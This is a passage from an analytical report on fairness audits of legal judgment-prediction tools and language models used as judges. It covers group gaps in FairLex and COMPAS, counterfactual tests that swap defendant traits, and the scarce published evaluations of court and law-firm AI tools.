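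A model can also widen a gap between groups in its training data. For *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a simple model to reproduce COMPAS's high-risk and low-risk labels. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label in the data and 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. Making yes-or-no predictions can be enough to widen a gap. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B went to prison and a model knew only each person's group, the most accurate rule would be to predict prison for everyone in A and nobody in B.

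### Audits by gender, age, language and region

Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) ran the largest audit of judgment-prediction models, *FairLex*. They call a model fair if it performs about equally well for every group, which is close to the equal-accuracy test. They trained small language models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and Chinese criminal courts, and tested them on later cases. The European models predicted which articles of the Convention the court found violated. The Swiss models predicted whether an appeal succeeded at least in part, and the Chinese models predicted which of six ranges the prison term fell in. The table gives macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

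| Court | Groups | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| European | Central and Eastern European states / other states | 70.2 / 48.7 |
| European | Female / male applicants | 60.6 / 54.4 |
| European | Applicants aged 35 or under / middle group / oldest group | 46.2 / 59.7 / 56.5 |
| Swiss | French / German / Italian | 70.6 / 68.2 / 65.2 |
| Swiss | Criminal law / public law | 83.4 / 56.9 |
| Chinese | Male / female defendants | 60.3 / 60.1 |
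| Chinese | Courts in Beijing / Sichuan | 66.8 / 56.4 |

The largest gap between countries is uncertain because the same paper puts it at 21.5 points in one set of results and about 17 in another. The models had lower F1 scores on cases against Western European states, but F1 doesn't show whether they predicted too many violations there or too few. The European and Swiss models use facts taken from finished judgments, so part of a gap may reflect how easy it is to infer the result from each group's judgments.

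A shortage of training data does not fully explain why models do worse on some groups. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) uses a dataset of 85,000 cases, about 50,000 in German, 31,000 in French and only 4,000 in Italian, and Italian had the lowest score. *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) notes similar imbalances between legal areas and regions. But across FairLex's ten comparisons, which include two on sorting US Supreme Court cases by topic, the smallest group did worst in only four. Swiss public law has more training cases than any other area but the lowest score. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that Swiss criminal rulings are easier to predict because they are more uniform.

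The gap between groups can also be much larger in some areas of law than in others. In Swiss public law, the model scored 57.4 on French cases and 56.2 on Italian ones. In criminal law, the scores were 82.4 and 69.4, so predictions for Italian-speaking defendants would be much less reliable than the five-point overall gap suggests.

In *HALF* (2025), Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues ran FairLex's European test on eight general-purpose language models. Three small Llama models scored between 12 and 25, with average gaps of 1.3 to 1.7 points between groups. Commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 scored between 46 and 60, with gaps of 5 to 7 points. Mekky and colleagues suggest that better legal reasoning may make models more sensitive to who the applicant is.

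A simpler explanation is that a model that gets nearly everything wrong has little room for a gap. At the middle of each range, the gap is about 8% of the score for the Llama models and 11% for the commercial ones. Similarly, the word-counting model in FairLex had a gap of only 6 points between the two groups of European states, against 17 for the language model, but it scored lower for both groups, so neither benefited from the smaller gap.

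### Training methods meant to close the gaps

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all cases, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Chalkidis and colleagues tried five alternatives. One puts equal numbers of cases from each group into every training batch. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives extra weight to whichever group the model currently performs worst on. Adversarial removal trains a second model to predict the group from the first model's internal numbers, and penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. The other two, IRM and V-REx, add penalties meant to keep training errors similar across groups.

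The table compares ordinary training with Group DRO. Each cell gives the average score across groups, then the score of the worst-off group.

| Groups | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| European, by state | 53.2 / 44.9 | 55.0 / 49.8 |
| European, by gender | 57.5 / 54.4 | 56.3 / 55.0 |
| European, by age | 54.1 / 46.2 | 52.6 / 44.3 |
| Swiss, by language | 67.8 / 65.0 | 70.5 / 69.9 |
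| Swiss, by legal area | 69.4 / 56.9 | 57.5 / 52.6 |
| Swiss, by region | 69.7 / 63.9 | 67.7 / 60.2 |
| Chinese, by gender | 60.2 / 60.1 | 59.2 / 57.9 |
| Chinese, by region | 59.3 / 56.4 | 58.9 / 55.7 |

Group DRO raised both the average and the worst score for Swiss languages and nearly removed the gap between them. It also shrank the gaps between Swiss legal areas, but only by making predictions worse for every area, including the one that was already worst off. Across all five methods and eight comparisons, the worst-off group's score rose in only 12 of 40 cases. None of the methods raised it for Swiss legal areas, Swiss regions or either Chinese comparison. A developer can't assume that any of these methods will work on a new court without testing it there.

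A different approach did no better in October 2026. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, drew on research showing that stereotypes sort groups by warmth and competence. They trained a legal language model with a penalty for giving words with opposite meanings on these two scales similar numerical representations. The model predicted which articles an applicant to the European Court of Human Rights said the state had violated, not what the court decided. The study used the same 11,000 judgments as FairLex.

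The study measured the gap between groups in the rate of predicting each article, averaged over seven articles. The gap rose from 14.9 to 15.6 points for the gender groups and fell from 11.9 to 11.7 for the ethnicity groups. The researchers had decided in advance that only a fall of at least 5 points would matter in practice. Replacing the word pairs with explicit ones such as man and woman didn't reduce the gender gap either.

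The penalty did change the explanations. After training with it, the words that a standard explanation tool marked as most important were worse at reproducing the model's predictions. Someone who audited only the explanations might have mistaken this for a change in fairness.

### The accuracy cost of fairness

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that critics of fairness adjustments overstate the resulting loss of accuracy, which the critics say will lead courts to release more people who go on to commit crimes. Risk tools are meant to estimate whether someone will commit a crime, but developers measure their accuracy against arrests, and American police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct. An adjustment that makes a tool less accurate at predicting arrests might therefore leave it just as accurate at predicting crime, or even make it more accurate.

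To test this, they adjusted their models so that Black people and everyone else would get a low-risk label at the same rate, then compared the labels with arrests over the next two years. The table below uses their counts for 1,244 people. The last row shows a rule that labels everyone low risk.

| Model | Black people labelled low risk | Others labelled low risk | Accuracy on rearrest, Black people | Accuracy on rearrest, others |
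|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 403 of 621 | 541 of 623 | 73% | 76% |
| Adjusted for equal rates | 607 of 621 | 614 of 623 | 59% | 72% |
| Everyone low risk | 621 of 621 | 623 of 623 | 58% | 71% |

The adjusted model reached equality by classifying almost everyone as low risk. It flagged 12 of the 262 Black people whom police rearrested. Its predictions are barely more accurate than the trivial rule's, so they would give a judge almost no information.

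Biased arrests seem unlikely to account for the lost accuracy. The adjustment moved a net 204 Black people from high risk to low risk, and police later rearrested 143 of them. For the adjustment not to have reduced accuracy on actual crime, at least 41 of those 143 would have to be innocent of any new offence, along with all 61 who were not rearrested. Some arrests are certainly wrongful. But when police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the main error in the data is that guilty white people go uncounted. That is a reason to label more white people high risk, whereas the adjusted model labelled fewer.

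Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also point out that judges care most about violent crime, while many rearrests are for minor offences. This is a better argument, but violent reoffending is rare, so a rule that classifies everyone as low risk would also look very accurate at predicting it.

The evidence is stronger for a milder adjustment, which aimed at equalised odds. Accuracy in predicting rearrest fell only from 76.5% to 75.9%, and the gap in false positive rates between Black people and others shrank from 17 percentage points to 5. But the model flagged far fewer people overall. Among those who were rearrested, it missed 51% of Black people, up from 24%, and 72% of others, up from 50%.

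Whether that is a drawback depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future offender does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as flagging someone wrongly. Even at 2.6, the adjusted model's mistakes would do about a third more harm in total. Someone who thinks it is worse to lock up a harmless person would prefer the adjusted model. Accuracy, which barely changed, can't settle this because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

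The argument that accuracy is measured against biased data applies at least as well to models that predict sentences. Researchers can in principle look for better evidence of crime than arrests, such as surveys that ask people about their own offending. No similar source records the sentence a court should have given, so nobody can check how much of the lost accuracy came from matching biased sentences.

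### Why small groups make audits uncertain

El Kacemi and colleagues sorted the judgments in their 1,000 test cases by keyword. Of these, 931 contained at least one of 40 gender keywords and 69 contained none. This split does not compare women with men. If the model predicts an article in about 30% of cases, the second group is small enough that chance alone can produce a difference of up to 11 percentage points between the two, at the usual 95% level. For ethnicity, the groups had 136 and 864 judgments, and the margin is about 8 points.

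El Kacemi and colleagues averaged the sizes of the gaps over several articles and ignored their direction, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. With 69 cases in the smaller group, a model that treated both groups identically would still show an average gap of roughly 3 to 5 points.

Error rates are even less reliable because each is calculated from only some of the cases. Article 10, on freedom of expression, came up in 77 of the 1,000 test cases. If these were spread evenly, the group of 69 would contain about five, and one more miss would raise its false negative rate for that article by 20 points. Macro F1 has a similar weakness, because only five test cases involved Article 9, on freedom of religion. If a group had one of them, that prediction could move its macro F1 over ten articles by 10 points.

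Results also vary by chance because training starts from random numbers. In one run, the warmth-and-competence penalty seemed to raise the model's macro F1 by 1.4 points. Over five runs, it lowered the score in four and by 1.4 points on average. El Kacemi and colleagues also calculated a 95% interval for the change in each article's gap. In every run, the interval included zero for at least five of the seven articles.

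When false negative rates are around 30%, measuring the gap between two groups to within 5 percentage points requires about 645 people in each group who went to prison. If 30% of defendants go to prison, that is about 2,150 test cases per group. The Swiss benchmark covers 20 years of rulings by the country's highest court but has only about 1,200 Italian cases outside its training set.

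## Experiments that change one fact about the defendant

If a model predicts longer sentences for men than for women, it may have learned a prejudice from past judgments, or the men in the test set may have committed worse crimes. Comparing error rates between groups can't settle this, because each group has its own cases. An experiment can. Researchers change the defendant's sex in a case file, leave the rest alone and see whether the predicted sentence moves. They call this a counterfactual test, and it has five steps:

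1. Take a real case file.
2. Choose a fact that should make no legal difference, such as the defendant's sex, and find or add the sentence that states it.
3. Write one version of the file for each value of that fact: "Defendant is male", "Defendant is female" and so on.
4. Give each version to the model in a separate prompt with the same instructions, so that it can't compare them.
5. Compare the answers within each case, and then average the differences over many cases.

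Suppose a model predicts 20 months for a theft when the defendant is a man and 18 when the same file describes a woman, and 100 and 90 months for a robbery. The woman's sentence is 10% shorter both times. If the gap persists over hundreds of cases, the defendant's sex must be the cause, because nothing else in the files differs. A regression on court records cannot establish the cause as firmly, since some unrecorded fact might explain the gap.

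### 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese cases

Hu and colleagues ran this test in *LLMs on Trial*, the study in which language models missed the actual sentence by about 65 months on average. They used 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and 65 attributes with 161 possible values in total. One version of each judgment for each value makes 177,100 files.

Of the 65 attributes, 25 concern the crime and the people involved, including the defendant's ethnicity, the victim's wealth and the season. The other 40 concern procedure, including the judge's religion, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast online. The researchers left out cases in which the law makes an attribute relevant. For example, they didn't vary the defendant's occupation in bribery cases, where holding public office can be part of the crime.

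Sixteen language models, released between January 2024 and January 2025, played the judge. The prompt asked for a sentence in months and told them to assume that any factor the file didn't mention, such as surrender or remorse, was absent. Hu and colleagues then measured three things:

- Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the attribute changes, in whatever direction.
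- Bias is a shift in one direction, such as shorter sentences for women across many cases.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that predictions are further from the court's actual sentence for one group than for another.

A model can be biased yet equally accurate for both groups. If the court gave 150 months and the model predicts 100 for a man and 200 for a woman, it is off by 50 months both times. But when a model is too harsh on everyone, bias usually comes with uneven accuracy, because the group with the longer predictions also has the larger errors.

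A separate regression for each attribute measures bias. Each regression includes a fixed effect for each case, a constant that absorbs everything the versions of that case have in common, so the estimate depends only on differences between those versions. Without these constants, the difference in sentences between a theft and a robbery would obscure a 10% effect. The outcome is the logarithm of the sentence, so the effects are roughly percentages.

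Each attribute needs one value as a reference, such as "male", which leaves 96 values to test for each model. At the 10% significance level, an unbiased model would still produce about 10 significant results by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that chance alone would produce at least as many significant results as each model had. That probability is 25% for 12 results and close to zero for 22.

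The main results come from 15 of the models run at temperature 0, the setting that makes answers least random. Each had between 12 and 39 significant results, with an average of 26, and 14 of the 15 had too many to be explained by chance. The paper describes these as counts of values out of 96, but its breakdown treats the same numbers as counts of attributes out of 65. Counting an attribute once when several of its values are biased only makes the test stricter, so the conclusion still holds.

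Most of the individual effects are modest. The table gives the approximate change in sentence for GLM-4 and GLM-4 Flash, two models from the same Chinese developer.

| Change in the file | GLM-4 | GLM-4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is female instead of male | −2.8% | +5.7% |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority instead of Han Chinese | +1.7% | −8.7% |
| Defendant has no savings instead of a million yuan | −5.4% | −11.1% |

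The largest of these effects is about seven months on a five-year sentence. Hu and colleagues report that the models' biases tended to match those earlier research had found in human judges, such as shorter sentences for women and longer ones for people whose official household registration is elsewhere. However, GLM-4 Flash was harsher on women and more lenient towards minorities. Personal traits produced bias more often than other facts did.

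More accurate models also tended to be more biased. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns how judges sentence also learns their biases. This is plausible, but the evidence depends heavily on one model, LFM 40B, which had by far the largest average error (111 months) and the fewest biased attributes. The correlation between average error and the number of biased attributes is −0.70 across all 15 models and −0.42 without LFM 40B. With only 14 models, the weaker correlation could be chance. LFM 40B also changed its answers so often that any bias would have been hard to detect.

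Newer and larger models were no fairer. But the models tested were released within about a year of each other, and most were small or mid-sized, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### How often the answers change

Hu and colleagues write that inconsistency averaged "over 15%" and, in the next sentence, that around 18% of judgments got different answers when an attribute changed. Their results for the 15 models average 20.6%, with a median of 17.3%. Two models, DeepSeek R1-32B and LFM 40B, raise the average by changing their answers in 55% and 59% of cases. The other 13 average 15.0%.

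At temperature 1, which allows much more randomness, the average is 67%. A model at that setting would often give a different sentence if sent the same file again, so most of the 67% probably has nothing to do with the edited facts. Some changes at temperature 0 may also be unrelated to the edits. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme that asked models which side should win a legal dispute. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even with identical wording and a temperature of 0.

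A counterfactual test therefore needs a measure of how often answers change when nothing relevant has changed. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured this by changing only the punctuation or swapping in a synonym, which flipped about 5% of decisions. They tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on short invented cases in ten fields, from hiring to criminal justice. Some pairs of cases differed in the person's name or race (James Smith became Jamal Washington, for example), and others in the prestige of a source or the phrasing of a statistic.

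Changing the name or race flipped 2.2% of decisions, fewer than the meaningless edits did, so there was no sign of racial bias. Changing prestige flipped 5.8% of decisions and changing the phrasing flipped 5.0%, and both rates were above 20% for investment decisions. All three rates were near zero for criminal justice decisions.

This result is more favorable than that of *LLMs on Trial*, but the test is much less sensitive. Each model judged only about ten criminal-justice cases with a changed name. Even if none of the roughly 110 pooled decisions had flipped, the true rate could be nearly 3%. The models also chose between fixed options, so the test could not detect a 5% longer prison term. Invented cases may also understate how often decisions flip. On 300 cases built from real Florida defendants in the COMPAS data, GPT-5.2 flipped its decision more often than the 11 models together did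 on the invented cases.

Basu and Chakraborty also tried a remedy in which the model only extracts the facts into a form and a fixed rule makes the decision. This reduced flips in seven of nine models, but GPT-5.2's flip rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it filled in the form inconsistently.

### Adam, Eve and two unnamed parents

Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, tested how language models divide a child's time between divorcing parents under Czech law. Lawyers wrote a realistic divorce case in two versions, one naming the parents Adam and Eve and the other calling them Parent1 and Parent2. The researchers gave one parent one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking, violence towards the other parent or moving the children to Prague without consent. Four models answered each combination 20 times, and 2,494 of the 2,880 answers were usable.

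The table shows the average percentage of time that each model gave the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31 | 33 | 35 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 32 | 49 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 27 | 33 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38 | 39 | 41 | 42 |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam, but Eve also took the parental leave and earns less. The same is true of Parent2, so the fair comparison is between Eve and Parent2. When a parent moved the children to Prague, the models gave Eve 20 points more than Adam and Parent2 13 points more than Parent1, so the names account for only about seven points. Overall, Llama 3.3 gave Eve slightly less time than Parent2. Some models may have guessed from the leave that Parent2 was the mother, which would hide part of the bias.

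Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the most alarming results. When Eve had repeatedly hurt the children, it gave her an average of 67% of the time with them, compared with 3% for Parent2. When she had been violent towards Adam, it gave her 68%, compared with 30% for Parent2. I suspect that some of these answers gave the other parent's share by mistake, since 68% is close to the 70% that parent would get if the violent one got 30%. GPT-5 nano gave an Eve who hurt the children 5.5% on average, and the spread fits 18 answers of 0%, one of 10% and one of 100%. It is hard to check whether any answers were reversed, because the researchers generally kept only the figures from successful runs, not the models' full answers.

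Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and ran no significance tests, but their repeated runs show that some models are unstable. When Adam injected drugs, GPT-5 nano gave him 15% of the parenting time on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points over identical prompts. A parent who asked the model twice could get very different predictions of the ruling.

### Changing the advocate instead of the defendant

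*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much a better lawyer helps a party when the judge is a language model. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so that competent lawyers could plausibly disagree. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty set-ups of the same or other models then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument per side, for a total of 24,000 trials.

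The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so every advocate would win about half its cases if the quality of the argument made no difference. They measured persuadability as the distance of an advocate's win rate from 50%, so it is 0.25 if one advocate wins 75% of its contests with another.

Every judge was persuadable. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average across all pairs of advocates, and between 63% and just over 90% in that judge's most lopsided pairing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were among the less persuadable, with averages of 60% to 63%, and DeepSeek's models were among the more persuadable.

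A low score isn't always a good sign, because a judge that can't tell a good argument from a bad one will also give every advocate about half the wins. Extra tests by Suttle and Lillis suggest that this happened with some models. GPT-5 nano, a small model, was one of the least persuadable judges when it did very little reasoning.

The researchers also checked whether stronger advocates won by raising better points. In half of the trials, the advocates had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, which should have helped the weaker ones catch up. The summary made little difference to most judges' scores. This is some evidence that presentation matters as well as content, although a weaker model may also make poor use of good material.

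No human judges decided the same cases from the same arguments, so the study can't show whether the models are easier to sway than people. The cases were also close, which is where arguments should matter most. The effect would be more worrying in easy cases, which the experiment left out.

### Language models and judges with the same file

Other experiments have given models cases that human judges had already decided. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which 31 US federal judges heard an appeal against a war-crimes conviction. The defendant was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and mocked the court. The precedent in the file favoured either upholding or reversing the conviction. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions.

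When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, all the judges with the unsympathetic defendant upheld it, but only 40% of those with the sympathetic one did. GPT-4o upheld it in 96% and 100% of runs. Across all four versions of the case, GPT-4o responded to precedent and not to sympathy, much like the law students in an earlier version of the experiment. The judges followed sympathy and, if anything, leaned against precedent. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons, so a model trained on written judgments would have had trouble detecting its influence.

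With only about eight judges per version, these percentages are rough. The 25 runs of GPT-4o are also repeated answers from one model, not answers from 25 independent judges.

Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote in four versions of a case. It predicted that 18 would uphold the conviction in three versions and 17 in the fourth, missing the effect of sympathy. It still missed the effect when told that sympathy influences real judges.

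GPT-4o had read summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out the details that made a defendant sympathetic. The researchers also tested four newer models that could read the whole file, running each at two temperatures. Sympathy had an effect in four of those eight runs, and in one of the four, the effect was in the opposite direction from its effect on the judges. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either temperature.

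*Silicon Formalism*, by Posner and Saran, uses an ordinary car accident case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a passenger's claim for $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap. The judges sat either in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident, or in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, here the state where both people lived. The experiment also varied the place of the accident and which party seemed more deserving.

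GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy did not influence GPT-5 or the judges.

A model that always follows the letter of the law is therefore not necessarily good at predicting what judges decide. Someone who predicted the legally correct answer for each of the 61 judges would have been right about half the time, no better than chance. The judges may have had reasons for departing from that answer. South Dakota's test leaves room for discretion, and legal realists argue that judges should sometimes depart from formal rules to reach a just result.

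In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decided cases like a student. That follows only if the judges departed from precedent because of their experience, and the experiment provides no evidence of this.

### Edited files and real cases

The counterfactual test is the best way to find out whether a particular fact changes a model's answer, but the edited file has to be believable. China's higher courts mostly try serious crimes, so a file that places an ordinary theft in a high court suggests that the description leaves out something grave. Court level was one of the strongest sources of bias in *LLMs on Trial*, and GLM-4's sentences were about 7% longer when the case was in a high court instead of a primary one. That difference may reflect a sensible inference rather than prejudice.

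Some edits contradict the rest of the case file. Hu and colleagues told the models to follow the edited sentence in such cases, which leaves the contradiction in place. *PROSE* (2026) handles this better in its method for writing guilty and innocent versions of the same case. The editor must replace any sentence that conflicts with the change and, if the defendant committed the same offence several times, apply the change to each occasion.

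Researchers can also build the file from a template. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) describes each defendant in a few lines giving age, race, earlier offences and the current charge, so the two versions differ only in the words for race. Real case files contain far more information.

Chinese judgments also rarely mention facts such as the judge's sexual orientation. Hu and colleagues' test mentions it in both versions of a case, so the mention alone can't explain a difference in the results. But it may still lead the model to use information that real judgments rarely include.

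Traits are also hard to change one at a time. Changing a defendant's name from James Smith to Jamal Washington suggests a different race, but a reader may also assume a different income or neighbourhood. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), an experiment with simulated jurors, helps separate these traits. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, each with one defendant who fits a common stereotype and another who contradicts it, such as a rich and successful member of a minority. If the jurors treat the two differently, they are reacting at least partly to wealth or status, not only to the group.

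Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is fair. A model that uses neighbourhood as a proxy for group but never sees the group will pass, because changing the group changes none of its inputs. Only a comparison between groups would reveal a gap in its predictions. An auditor could change the neighbourhood as well, but would first have to suspect that it affected the predictions.

Results from one country may not apply in another. Household registration and Communist Party membership, two of the attributes Hu and colleagues tested, have no close equivalent in most legal systems. A model may also respond differently to the same trait in another language or under another criminal code. Even two models from one developer differed in whether they gave women longer or shorter sentences, so a court or law firm would need to test the exact model it plans to use on its own kind of case.

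## Evidence from tools used in courts and law firms

Few courts or law firms have published a test of the exact tool they use on their own cases. Most of what they have published covers whether staff liked a tool and how much time it saved, and very little concerns tools that forecast rulings.

### France's two experiments

In November 2016 the French start-up Predictice won a government prize for software that used past appeal-court rulings to calculate how much compensation courts award, such as for unfair dismissal. Judges at the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tried the software on civil cases for about three months in spring 2017.

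The justice ministry and the Rennes court concluded in a joint statement that October, reprinted in Artificial Lawyer's *French Magistrates See ‘No Additional Value’ in Predictive Legal AI* (2017), that the software needed marked improvement and, as it stood, offered nothing extra to judges, who already had good tools for analysing case law. The ministry repeated this in December in the Sénat's *Expérimentation de la justice prédictive* (2017), and later told the Assemblée nationale that lawyers had also found the software unsuited to their needs. None of these statements gives an accuracy figure, so they can't show whether the software's amounts were close to what the courts later awarded.

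For *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019) interviewed the company's project leader and four judges at one of the two courts, about half of those who took part there. The judges had tried the software a few times and dropped it because it returned too many irrelevant rulings or didn't let them search by the criteria they wanted. There were also technical problems. Many judges had such old computer systems that they saw only a degraded version of the interface, and visitors from other courts couldn't connect to the wifi.

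The judges also needed the software less than the company had assumed. Those who handled dismissals already shared a spreadsheet that calculated a figure from the employee's age and years of service. For bodily injury, courts across the country used a reference scale written by judges. The judges were interested, though, in looking up their own rulings to see how far they were from the average. One looked up a colleague and told him he was below it.

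Artificial Lawyer argued at the time that the judges had missed the point, since software can search far faster than a person even if its answers are no better. But speed is of little use to a judge who then has to sort through irrelevant results. Four interviews about a 2017 product don't show how well a current one would do, though old computers and existing spreadsheets could also cause an accurate tool to fail.

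The ministry then tried to build its own tool. *Publication du décret n° 2020-356 portant création du traitement « DataJust »*, by the senator Sueur (2020), describes a decree of 27 March 2020 that let the ministry run a data system called DataJust for two years. Another senator, Mizzon (2020), writes in *Algorithmes et justice prédictive* that the system was meant to develop a reference scale for compensating bodily injury. Lawyers objected immediately. The ministry gave the project up in early 2022, before the two years were over. That January the deputy Hetzel (2022), in *Justice prédictive DataJust*, sent the justice minister a written question about the project, but the question lapsed without an answer when his term ended in June.

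A scale like this is easy to test for accuracy by withholding a year of awards and comparing them with its figures, but it is much harder to say whether past awards should set future ones. If courts have undercompensated some injuries, its figures for those injuries will be too low. The working group that later wrote an AI report for the Ministère de la Justice saw no reason for the ministry to pursue predictive justice for now.

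### Tools that show judges past sentences

The U.S. Sentencing Commission has run an online tool called Judiciary Sentencing Information since 2021. A judge enters the sentencing guideline, the offence level and the criminal history category. The tool shows how many people with the same combination were sentenced over five years, what share went to prison, and the average and median terms. Licoppe and Dumoulin mention similar systems from the 1990s in Canada and Scotland, which helped judges find comparable cases without producing a decision for them.

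The American tool only summarises past sentences, so it makes no forecasts whose accuracy could be tested. Researchers could instead test whether judges who consult it give sentences closer to the median, and whether that is an improvement. It might not be, because the median reflects any disparities in the past sentences, and two people with the same offence level and criminal history can still differ in ways that matter.

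In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak introduced software that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape based on past cases, leaving the decision to the judge. Some Chinese courts use software that finds similar cases and warns the judge when a draft sentence departs from them. Counting how often final sentences match the software's figure wouldn't test either tool, because judges see the recommendation or warning before deciding the sentence.

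### Forty-five tools and seven evaluations

The widest survey of tools in use is Sargeant's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research. Sargeant found 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system, mostly in civil, family and administrative justice. Of these, 27 were live, 12 were pilots and 6 were still exploratory.

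Only 7 of the 45 tools had a public evaluation. Another 37 had none, and one was in a trial that was still running. The proportion was similar among tools in daily use, where 22 of 27 had no public evaluation. Of the seven evaluations, three were by government bodies assessing their own tools, three were by academics, and one was commissioned by a vendor.

Most of these tools transcribe hearings, summarise files, search documents or give legal information, and almost none forecasts a ruling. The closest to a forecasting tool is probably a machine-learning system that Fletchers Solicitors uses to sort negligence claims, since sorting them means guessing which are worth pursuing. The system is live and has no published evaluation.

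The review therefore can't be used to judge how well court-prediction products work, but it shows how rarely anyone publishes a test even of simpler tools, whose output is much easier to check. Anyone with the recording of a hearing can check a transcript the same day, whereas checking a forecast of a lawsuit may mean waiting years for the outcome. Sargeant cautions that a tool with no public evaluation may still have been tested internally.

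Developers also disclose little about the tools. They don't name the model behind 26 of the 45, and for another six they describe it only as proprietary. They report that a person reviews the output of 17 tools and that nobody reviews the output of 10. For the other 18, they leave this unclear. Academic researchers mostly test other models. Sargeant's review includes benchmark studies on predicting Employment Tribunal outcomes, but their scores are weak evidence of how well products built on other models perform.

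The published evaluations vary widely in quality. When the Home Office tested software that summarises asylum cases, specialists checked every summary first and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The result is clear, but the Home Office didn't explain the errors. The developers of Caddy, an assistant for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, reported that 80% of its draft answers were good enough to use without changes. They haven't published what they counted as good enough or how they judged it.

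Measuring a tool's performance separately for different groups can reveal problems that don't show in its overall score. Justice Connect, an Australian organisation, uses a language model to send requests for free legal help to the right team. In 2021 Mistica and colleagues found that the model had an F1 score of 0.67 overall but 0.54 for older people. In one area of law it scored 0.91 overall and 0.57 for older people, so the gap didn't come only from the kinds of legal problem they had. No UK study in Sargeant's review breaks down a tool's performance by group in this way.

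Criminal-justice tools are no better documented. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of such tools in Britain, found that the available information was often too limited to evaluate them satisfactorily. The Council on Criminal Justice similarly complained in its *AI Taxonomy* (2026) that promotion of AI's benefits has outpaced shared standards for evaluating it.

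### Checking a vendor's accuracy claim

Two claims in Sargeant's review, both about legal research and case handling, show what a buyer would also need to know about forecasting tools.

Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools on 202 questions. They found that Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, gave false or unsupported content (hallucinations) in its answers to 33% of them. Thomson Reuters disputed this and put the product's accuracy at roughly 90%. The difference is too large to be due to chance, because a 33% rate on 202 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 40%.

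The two tests may have used different questions. Magesh and colleagues included some that rested on a false premise, which users do ask but a vendor's test might leave out. The tests may also have used different definitions of an error. For example, graders could disagree about whether to accept an answer that states the law correctly but cites a case that doesn't support it. To settle the matter, Thomson Reuters would have to disclose its questions, the answers, its grading rules and which version of the product it tested.

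The developers of Aura, a legal assistant from Northern Ireland, report "over 99% efficiency" in classifying documents and a 93% cut in the time for a first assessment of a case. "Efficiency" isn't a standard measure of classification. If it means accuracy, readers need to know how many types of document there were and how common each was to interpret the figure. A 93% cut would reduce a one-hour assessment to about four minutes, but if a lawyer then spent half an hour checking the result, the saving would fall to 43%. Sargeant found too little detail about the methods and sample sizes to assess either figure.

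The civil-litigation model of Lera and colleagues was right for 61% of documents overall. It was more than 90% confident on only about one document in twenty, and was right for at least 95% of those. A company selling forecasts from the same model could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy and still mislead buyers by omitting that the figure covers only those documents.

| What the vendor should disclose | What could otherwise go wrong |
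|---|---|
| Which documents the model read, and their dates | The text may contain the court's own findings |
| Which cases it left out of the test | Settled and withdrawn cases may be missing |
| The share of cases that got a forecast | The model may have skipped the hard ones |
| The number of test cases and when courts decided them | The score may be luck, or out of date |
| The score of a trivial rule on the same cases | An 80% score is worthless if 80% of plaintiffs lose |
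| Whether judges or parties saw the forecasts | The forecasts may have influenced the results |

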